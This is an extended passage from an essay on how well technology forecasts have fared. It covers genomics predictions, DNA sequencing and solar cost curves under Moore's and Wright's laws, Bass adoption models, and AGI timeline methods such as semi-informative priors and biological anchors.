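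Even the wording of Collins's forecast is uncertain. The published list, which he called verbatim, included "a ban on genetic discrimination" in the United States. A slide from two months later (Collins 2010, in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*) lists "reasonably effective" federal solutions to discrimination and privacy problems. A 2008 American law fits the second version better, because it covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.

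His slides also had lists for 2020 and 2030, which are harder on him.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and similar conditions | New cholesterol drugs from 2015, but little for the two diseases named |
| 2020 | Cancer treatment precisely matched to each tumour's molecular profile | Routine for some cancers, while many patients had no matching drug |
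| 2020 | Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | Psychiatrists still diagnosed from symptoms |
| 2020 | Signs that altering genes in eggs, sperm or embryos could be safe | No good evidence of safety; China jailed a scientist who had announced edited babies |
| 2030 | Average lifespan of 90 | About 79 in the United States in 2024 |

In 2010, Collins defended the slow results by citing what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. This may well be true of genomics, but anyone can say it about any late technology, and without dates we can't tell a delay from a mistake. The cancer forecast looks premature, but the lifespan forecast looks wrong, since American life expectancy has risen by only about two years since 2000.

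### The case for slow diffusion

Two British researchers, Nightingale and Martin (2004), had already offered a more sober forecast. *The myth of the biotech revolution* argued that biotechnology in medicine was following a well-established pattern of "slow and incremental technology diffusion". They found that several measures of output had not kept up with research spending. According to BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, they showed that spending had grown tenfold worldwide while the number of new drugs stayed about the same.

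They thought early successes had come from the easiest problems, and that understanding how the body works did not necessarily lead to new medicines. They attributed the hype to the need for funding. Nobody funds a start-up or a genome project without expecting large returns by a certain date, so the people who need the money have to raise expectations. This resembles Flyvbjerg's account of planners who understate costs to win approval, and is a good reason to discount forecasts from anyone seeking funds.

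Nightingale and Martin's outside view did better than Collins's story about John, but it had weaknesses. New drugs take ten years or more to reach patients, so the output of 2004 reflected the science of the early 1990s, before anyone had sequenced a human genome. Counting drugs also gives a cure the same weight as a slightly better painkiller. American approvals of new drugs roughly doubled between the 2000s and the late 2010s, and engineered proteins became some of the best-selling medicines in the world. Scannell, writing for the OECD on the falling productivity of drug research, acknowledges an upturn since 2010 but considers it modest compared with the earlier decline. Nightingale and Martin's forecast of slow change has held up well, but "myth" was too strong, because a technology that spreads slowly can still matter a great deal.

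### Cheap sequencing and slow medicine

Although the treatments were late, the cost of reading DNA fell faster than almost anyone expected. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes NHGRI's figures, puts the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold fall. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a roughly 1,000-fold (2¹⁰) increase over two decades.

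Most of the gap opened after 2007. NHGRI estimated that sequencing a genome cost about $7.1 million in October 2007, so the cost had halved about every 20 months since 2001, a little faster than Moore's law. In January 2008 the institute's centres switched to new machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once, and by October the cost was about $340,000. At the earlier rate, this fall would have taken about seven years. Extending the 2001–2007 trend to 2022 would have given a cost of about $14,000 per genome, nearly thirty times the actual cost.

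The cost of reading each letter fell even more steeply, because sequencing a genome in 2022 took about five times as much reading as in 2001. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the old machines had to cover the genome six times to produce a reliable sequence, while the main new ones had to cover it thirty times because they read shorter pieces.

People who set targets for sequencing costs did better than the trend. In 2003 Collins called sequencing a genome for $1,000 within a decade one of his institute's "most audacious goals". NHGRI began funding the research in 2004, when a draft genome cost about $10 million, and aimed to reach $100,000 in five years. The cost fell below $100,000 in 2009. It was still about $1,500 in 2016, according to ITIF (2018), so the $1,000 genome arrived only a few years late. These forecasters were funding the technology they predicted, as the founders of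 ARPA's network had done.

A forecaster who used this cost curve to measure medical progress would have been badly wrong. NHGRI's figures cover the cost of producing DNA sequence but not of interpreting it. Sboner (2011) expected interpretation to take a growing share of each project's cost as sequencing got cheaper. Interpretation was difficult because most variants have small effects, which also spoiled John's tests. And a drug company that knows which gene to target still has to find a molecule that works safely in people. Scannell blames the low yield of human trials partly on laboratory models that don't predict what a drug will do in a patient, and cheaper sequencing does little to improve those models.

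The clearest example is the gene for cystic fibrosis, which Collins's laboratory and several others found in 1989 after years of searching that cost an estimated $50 million. Collins wrote that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same in a few days. But the first drug to correct the faulty protein didn't reach patients until 2012, and it suited only about 4% of them. A combination that could help about 90% followed in 2019. Even if the search had taken only a few days, most patients would still have waited about thirty years after the gene's discovery for a drug that corrected the protein.

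## Which trends and adoption patterns have predicted well?

The falling cost of DNA sequencing was one of the few aspects of genetic engineering that forecasters could plot on a graph. Researchers have gathered dozens of similar cost series for other technologies and tested how accurately a forecaster could have extended them. They have done the same, less thoroughly, for adoption curves, which track how many people own or use a product each year. These are the best-tested kinds of data in technology forecasting, and cost series have predicted much better than adoption curves.

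### Two laws of falling costs

Moore's law began as the engineer Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip. Forecasters now use the name more generally, for the claim that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. In natural logarithms, which turn a constant percentage into a constant amount, the law is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − d + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the cost, d is the average yearly fall and n is noise, the unpredictable part of each year's change. A d of 0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. In this version the noise accumulates. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels dearer this year, the forecast for every later year goes up too.

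Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed a different law in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, relates cost to the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = a × Q⁻ᵇ,

where Q is cumulative output and a and b are constants estimated from past data. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at 0.38, so each doubling cut the cost by about 23%. Ford's Model T also followed Wright's law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

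The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Under Moore's law the price falls at a steady rate over time, regardless of production, whereas under Wright's law a subsidy that speeds up production also brings forward the next price cut. The two laws are hard to tell apart because output of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative output Q grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law makes the cost fall at a steady rate of b × r, as it would under Moore's law. Cumulative output of solar panels grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year. With b = 0.38, Wright's law gives a rate of price decline of 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121 a year, which matches the measured rate.

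The Second World War offers a partial test, since governments ordered more aircraft and ships for reasons that had little to do with price. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report that a study of wartime production found that the extra demand lowered costs, and that Wright's law and a simple time trend predicted about equally well. They consider the choice between the two laws an open question.

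### Testing the laws on old data

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting. They fit a law to data from before some past year, forecast the years that followed, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas forecast progress in 62 technologies, using between 10 and 39 years of data on each. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. This often happens when a model has more parameters than can be estimated reliably from a short data series. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

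Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency later estimated the 2020 average for new large solar farms at 5.7 cents. That is equivalent to about 8.5 cents for a household, using Nagy and colleagues' rule of thumb that large systems cost two-thirds as much as household ones. The forecast was somewhat optimistic, but the outcome was well within the error range.

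In a larger study, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tried to predict how large the errors in such forecasts would be. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because these showed no clear improvement. For the other 53, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate their theory predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of their data series were long enough to test this.

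Lafond and colleagues then ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies. They based each forecast on the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. For most purposes, a forecaster can therefore extrapolate from time alone, without predicting production.

Moore's law also predicted transistor counts, its original subject, well in one test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes researchers who fitted the law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the actual figures for the next four years fell within the ranges they had calculated.

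### How wrong a cost forecast should be

The theory that Farmer and Lafond tested starts from a formula that takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost h years ahead. Assume that each year's noise is independent of the others and has variance σ². The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- **Future noise.** Each of the next h years adds noise with a variance of σ². The variances of independent amounts add up, so the total is hσ².
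- **A wrong trend.** The forecaster estimates the yearly fall by averaging m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. Extending the trend for h years multiplies the error by h and its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/m.

Past noise is independent of future noise, so these two variances also add up:

variance of the forecast error = σ² × (h + h²/m).

The second term grows with the square of the forecast horizon. It is smaller than the first when the horizon is shorter than the period the data cover, and larger when the horizon is longer.

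For solar panels, σ is about 0.15. With ten years of data and a horizon of ten years, the variance is

0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45.

The standard deviation is √0.45, or 0.67. Since y is a logarithm, this means a factor of e^0.67, or about 2, so the cost should end up between half and twice the central forecast about two-thirds of the time. If panels cost $1 per watt today and the price is falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast is 37 cents and the range is 19 to 72 cents, so the forecaster can be fairly sure that panels will get cheaper, but not by how much.

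Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors of real forecasts are about twice what the formula predicts, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to be followed by similar ones. Doubling the variance widens the band from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 2.6. With this correction and 33 years of data, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

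The formula may also explain why forecasts about information technology have come true more often than other forecasts, a pattern Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. The table shows the results of applying the uncorrected formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three technologies, again with ten years of data and a ten-year horizon.

| Technology | Average yearly fall (d) | Yearly noise (σ) | Forecast cost of $1 worth after ten years | Band |
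|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.7 cents | 0.2 to 2 cents |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 37 cents | 19 to 72 cents |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 82 cents | 57 cents to $1.17 |

Transistors have the widest forecast band, about a factor of three either way. But the trend is so steep that a forecaster who got the price wrong by that much would still have correctly predicted that computers would become vastly cheaper. Aluminium has the narrowest band, yet a forecaster could not be sure whether its cost would rise or fall.

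### Experts against trend lines

Governments usually get forecasts of energy costs from specialists or large economic models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares the ranges experts had earlier given for the future costs of six energy technologies with simple extrapolations. Meng and colleagues used Moore's and Wright's laws to produce their own ranges from the data available in various past years, then checked both sets against actual costs in 2019.

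The extrapolations' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the extrapolations' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic about nearly all of them. The researchers warned against concluding that extrapolation usually beats experts, since they had compared only a few related technologies over at most ten years. That caution is sensible because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries all benefited from the same wave of subsidies and investment, so the six technologies provide much less evidence than six independent tests would.

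Other surveys of experts have also overestimated future costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power had become cheaper far faster than experts predicted in 2015. By 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the 2015 group had forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries, which suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

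The economic models were further off. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, which would have cut costs by about 23% over the decade, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% in total.

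Way and colleagues acknowledge that the modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts, but governments used them to judge what climate policies would cost. The projections went wrong partly because many of the models set a floor below which the price of solar power could never fall. Modellers added floors and other limits because a model using Wright's law might otherwise show cheap solar power being installed faster than anyone could build it. They had little evidence for where to set the floors, and real prices repeatedly fell below them.

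Way and colleagues hindcast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs fell within the 95% ranges from Wright's law. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the data were short and noisy, though the ranges were wide enough to reflect this. These hindcasts had an unfair advantage over the economic models because they used the amounts of equipment later installed, which the models had also underestimated. But that advantage doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy. Way and colleagues mention a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs that used Wright's law without knowledge of future installations, and it was far more accurate than any of the economic models' projections at the time.

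### Technologies that did not get cheaper

All these successes concern technologies that were already improving. Way and colleagues write that for the vast majority of technologies, costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Mining and drilling have improved greatly, but companies have used up the deposits that were easiest to reach, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Oil companies have captured carbon dioxide for 50 years to push more oil out of the ground, and the cost of capturing it has not fallen. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive.

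Most technologies don't improve, but 53 of Farmer and Lafond's 66 did, probably because of where the data came from. The database consists largely of series that earlier researchers had published as examples of falling costs, and Lafond and colleagues warn that it is not a representative sample. Someone with a new technology and no price history therefore can't use 53 out of 66 as the base rate for whether its cost will fall.

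Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's whole record to decide which ones to drop. The 13 they left out included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. A utility ordering a reactor in 1970 would have needed prices from the 1980s to know that nuclear power belonged on that list. The hindcasts therefore show how well a forecaster can extend a trend that turns out to be real, which is easier than telling early on whether there is one. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so the tests also leave out the effect of the 1970s oil shocks on those trends. But experts did no better, and Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power for several decades.

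A cost can also fall for decades and then level off because only part of it was falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind power into components, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. Solar panels became about 12% cheaper each year, and so did everything else needed to build a solar farm. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing them and connecting them to the grid did not fall. Manufacturers had made wind power cheaper mainly by building bigger turbines, which are probably harder to install.

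Suppose a turbine costs $800 per kilowatt and its installation costs a fixed $600. If the turbine's cost falls 4% a year for 25 years, it reaches $288, but the total drops only from $1,400 to $888 and can never go below $600. By this reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35, while solar power falls to about $8.

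In 2022 Way, Farmer and colleagues knew of no evidence for cost floors and refused to use them. The newer result shows that forecasters can sometimes find a floor by measuring the parts of a cost separately. It does not justify the old models, whose floors were mostly guesses about solar power.

New technologies rarely have enough data for these methods. For hydrogen electrolysers, *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable versions of Wright's law give very different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of output. The forecasts depend on assumptions such as whether experience in one country's factories lowers costs in another's. Forecasters can also borrow a learning rate from older technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts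 rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs tailoring to its site, instead of guessing costs. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. Tested on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the method gave ranges that overlapped with actual costs 83–100% of the time. This is a promising use of analogy because there is a clear reason for simple, standardised products to get cheaper faster. But the test covered only technologies whose cost history was already known.

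### The Bass model of adoption

A low price doesn't guarantee that people will buy something. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that the spread of small-scale technologies such as heat pumps and electric cars depends on many non-technical conditions that vary by country. Forecasts are especially uncertain in the early years, when there is little data.

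Successful products usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Sales grow exponentially at first, then slow down as the market fills up. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes standard formulas for fitting such curves and predicting when one technology will replace another. The best-known model of how new consumer products spread is one that Frank Bass, an American professor of marketing, published in 1969. Bass assumed that people buy either because of outside influences such as advertising or because others already have the product. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, the proportion of the remaining ones who buy in the next year is

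p + q × F,

where p measures the outside influence and q the influence of earlier buyers.

In a 1990 review of 213 applications of such models, p averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. If 10 million households will eventually buy a product, 3% of them, or 300,000, buy it in the first year, when nobody owns one yet. In the second year, 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03, or about 4.1%, of the remaining 9.7 million buy it, which is about 400,000 households. Sales keep rising while word spreads, then fall because few households are left. They peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about six with these values.

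Bass used the model to forecast that American sales of colour televisions would peak in 1968, when manufacturers were planning for much more growth, and sales did turn down soon afterwards. The model has also fitted the sales history of many other products. But fitting past sales is much easier than predicting future ones, because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will level off. Heeler and Hustad found in 1980 that the model needed about ten years of data, including the peak, to give stable results. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that its estimates of the final market tend to be close to the number of buyers so far. Bass and two colleagues conceded in a 1990 review that by the time there is enough data to estimate the model reliably, it is too late to forecast with it.

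Forecasters who can't wait often borrow p and q from similar products. Small differences between the products they choose can matter a great deal. The official in the fuel cell example might consider three older appliances:

| Borrowed from | p | q | Share of eventual buyers after 5 years | After 10 years | Sales peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average product | 0.03 | 0.38 | 33% | 81% | Year 6 |
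| A slow starter (invented) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 13% | 55% | Year 9 |
| A slow starter that people copy quickly (invented) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 19% | 76% | Year 8 |

The official cannot work out from these numbers how many households will eventually want a fuel cell. That estimate has to come from a survey or a guess, and any error in it leads directly to an error in the sales forecast.

Forecasts based on the histories of earlier products have sometimes been accurate. Before DirecTV launched its satellite television service in 1994, Bass and several colleagues combined such histories with a survey of buying intentions, and their forecast for the first five years was close. But companies and consultants have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. In 2013, Goodwin and colleagues ran a more systematic test, using the records of older consumer electronics to forecast American sales of newer ones.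 They found large errors however they used the older products, even though this was a fairly easy case, with only electronic goods sold in one country.

Farmer and Lafond tested cost forecasts with thousands of hindcasts and produced a tested formula for the errors, but nobody seems to have done the same for adoption. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's review of this research, lists a study of how predictable the spread of technology is, but that study is still in progress. Until such studies appear, a Bass curve borrowed from another product is best treated as a quantitative analogy. It can suggest a plausible range of adoption speeds, particularly if the forecaster borrows curves from several products.

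### How long countries take to adopt

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that a technology reached a given country an average of 45 years after its invention, a delay known as the adoption lag.

Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags have become much shorter. The average lag was about 50 years for the telephone, invented in 1876, and about 15 years for the mobile phone, which they date from 1973. Across all 15 technologies, the lag was roughly four years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

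This is useful as a base rate. In 1990, it would have given a forecaster reason not to expect mobile phones to take as long as the telephone had. It is less reliable when extrapolated. If the lag shrinks by four years per decade, a 15-year lag for a technology invented in 1973 falls to zero for one invented around 2010, and becomes negative after that. The sample is also probably missing recent inventions that spread slowly, because it includes only technologies that had already spread widely enough for somebody to collect data on them. And the lag measures when a technology arrives, which can be long before most people have it. Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later found that poor countries were catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

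### When a trend is worth extending

A trend needs a long record to forecast well. By the error formula, with σ at 0.15 and a horizon of ten years, the band is a factor of 2.3 with five years of data, 2.0 with ten and 1.7 with thirty. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern in practice: forecasts kept improving as records lengthened to 16 years, the longest they could test properly. No amount of data gets the factor below 1.6, because future noise remains. Extending the horizon widens the band more than a longer record can narrow it. With ten years of data, the factor grows to 3.2 at a horizon of twenty years and more than 5 at thirty. Ciarli, Coad and Rafols (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technology Futures*, reviewed 22 quantitative methods and concluded that those meant for forecasting suit only quite short horizons.

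Whatever has been driving the trend also has to continue, as the National Research Council warns. The error formula allows for ordinary changes in a trend, since some of the 53 series contain them, but a database of products already on sale contains nothing like the jump from TNT to the atomic bomb. Forecasters can sometimes see a change coming. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Once it does, Moore's and Wright's laws will give different forecasts. Under Wright's law, slower growth means prices fall more slowly, and solar power in 2050 costs $12–15 per megawatt-hour instead of $8.

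The forecaster's question also needs to be about what the data measure. Sequencing costs were a poor guide to new medicines for this reason, and solar costs can mislead in the same way. The usual figure for solar power is the average cost of generating a unit of electricity over the life of the equipment, regardless of when the sun shines. A government could have an accurate forecast of $8 per megawatt-hour and still badly misjudge the cost of a reliable electricity supply in winter, which also depends on the price of storing electricity for weeks or months.

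## How have forecasts of AI capabilities based on past data fared?

Forecasters had decades of solar panel prices to extend, but the best-known AI forecasts are about when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no price and no earlier instance. AGI usually means software that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. Forecasters have used four methods to predict AGI or the progress leading up to it.

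| Method | History used | Forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | How long other ambitious research took | 8% chance of AGI by 2036 | Not yet due |
| Biological comparison | Computation in brains and evolution, plus trends in computing | AGI around the 2050s | Not yet due, but one input grew much faster than forecast |
| Judgment | Whatever each forecaster thought relevant | Average chance of 10% to 25% for four AI results | All four happened |
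| Trends | Test scores up to 2024 | Progress at the same rate | Most measures of ability sped up in 2024, and a separate measure, of how well OpenAI's models predict text, sped up in 2026 |

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts until more time has passed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND paper drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell whether forecasters are well calibrated. For now, people can check only the assumptions behind the forecasts and any shorter-term predictions.

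### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much work researchers have done and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to researchers building AGI the next year.

One answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number N that the forecaster chooses:

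chance of success next year = 1/(N + n).

In the first year n is zero, so 1/N is the chance that researchers would have succeeded that year. Davidson's central choice was N = 300, which makes that chance about 0.33%. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%. The drop is small because someone who expected the work to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that nobody finished it in decades.

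The answer depends on N and on when the forecaster starts counting. Davidson considered counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought with symbols. The table shows the rule's results for the end of 2026.

| N | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
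| 50 | 0.23% | 0.83% | 1.3% |
| 300 | 0.15% | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The highest figure is 18 times the lowest. The start date matters a lot when N is 50 but very little when N is 1,000, because a forecaster who expected a very long wait learns little from failure, however many years it has lasted.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build suggested an N between 50 and 300. Developments that transformed work and society suggested at least 130, assuming history contains only two. Well-known mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, suggested 170. The fourth class was other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Davidson argued that N should be at least 100, because applying a lower value to all of these technologies would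 imply an implausible number of breakthroughs.

This is another example of the reference class problem, and Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures had the best data but were the least like AGI. The technologies were the most relevant, but Davidson listed only successes (11 of them, with a median time to completion of 75 years), and leaving out failures makes success look easier than it is.

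A forecaster also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting calendar years, 8% when counting years of work by individual researchers, and 15% when counting growth in computing power. The last two estimates were higher because research effort and computing power were both increasing quickly, which meant more attempts in the coming years. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

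The semi-informative priors method shows that a long record of failure can't justify a chance of AGI close to zero, which only a very large N can do. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, was therefore too harsh in calling it "useless" on the grounds that AI research has no clear-cut first trial. But the method deliberately ignores how good AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term chances too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low, because AI has improved so much since then.

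Some people base their forecasts on the number of past AI booms instead of the number of years. AI funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now called AI winters, and a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that forecasters assume there won't be a third. Both booms ended in disappointment, but two cases are an even smaller reference class than the four countries on which Denis Healey based his mistaken forecast about nuclear weapons.

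An AI winter is mainly a loss of funding and confidence, and the technology can keep improving during one, as chess programs did in both past winters. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, guessed that a collapse in investment would delay AGI by only a year or two, because a rich company such as Google would buy its rivals' data centres and continue the work. Another reader replied that investors would also stop paying for new chip factories, so computing power would no longer grow exponentially. This seems a more serious obstacle than Alexander allowed. Past booms are a good reason to take late dates for AGI seriously, but they don't show when a third winter would start.

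### Brains, evolution and computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as biological anchors. The human brain is the only general intelligence that exists, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation AGI would need and when someone could afford it. The forecast is a much more careful version of the old argument that human-level AI would arrive with human-level computing power.

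Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so if an AI could learn as efficiently as a person does over that time, training it would take 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations, only ten times as many as GPT-3 took.

But AI systems need far more experience than people do. Cotra's middle estimates therefore imagined an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain and multiplied three quantities:

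training computation = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

The length of a lesson depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. If lessons last an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra considered lessons lasting from seconds to years.

Cotra's highest estimate was based on evolution. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* explains that this estimate counts the computation done by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. Tiny worms did nearly all of it because there were so many of them. Cotra put the total at about 10⁴¹ operations, although Alexander's later account gives 10⁴⁵.

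Cotra took a weighted average of these estimates and projected how quickly developers would gain access to more computation. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews the Bio Anchors forecast using a report card by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions made by Cotra, and by Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, with data from the research group Epoch AI. The key quantity, effective computation, grows when developers buy more computing power and when they find training methods that need less of it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

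That difference greatly affects the date. By Alexander's reckoning, the forecast covered about a trillion-fold increase in effective computation, or twelve orders of magnitude. This takes about 22 years at the expected rate of 3.6-fold a year (12 / log₁₀ 3.6), but only 12 years at the measured rate. Cotra also expected growth to slow down eventually, which made the forecast date later. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

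Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computing fairly well. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast training methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to make computation go about 30% further each year, but they made it go about 200% further.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, with 44 times less computation. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than they would on something as broad as AGI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The image recognition rate was therefore already too low, and Cotra's adjustment made the error larger.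 Cotra had warned readers that this part of the model had received the least attention.

Several critics noticed weaknesses at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, and mentioned the thin evidence on training methods almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for quantities that should have been ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

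One of Alexander's readers suspected that, even with the right figure for training methods, Cotra would have adjusted other numbers to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose because no other study of the subject existed at the time. This isn't quite right, because Cotra mentioned Grace's 2013 study of six fields but decided not to examine it in detail. By Cotra's account, though, that study suggested similar or slightly slower progress, so using it would not have helped.

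*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can know yet whether that estimate was wrong, because nobody has built AGI. Alexander's view that the forecast was about twenty years too late therefore rests on comparing it with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome. The measured growth rates show that one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong, but not that brains and worms were a good way to estimate the total.

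### What forecasters and researchers expected

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of the forecasts have since come due, and in 2025 the organisers published the participants' scores for the first 38 of 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

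The AI questions were about how well language models would do on three tests and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
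| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But these four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

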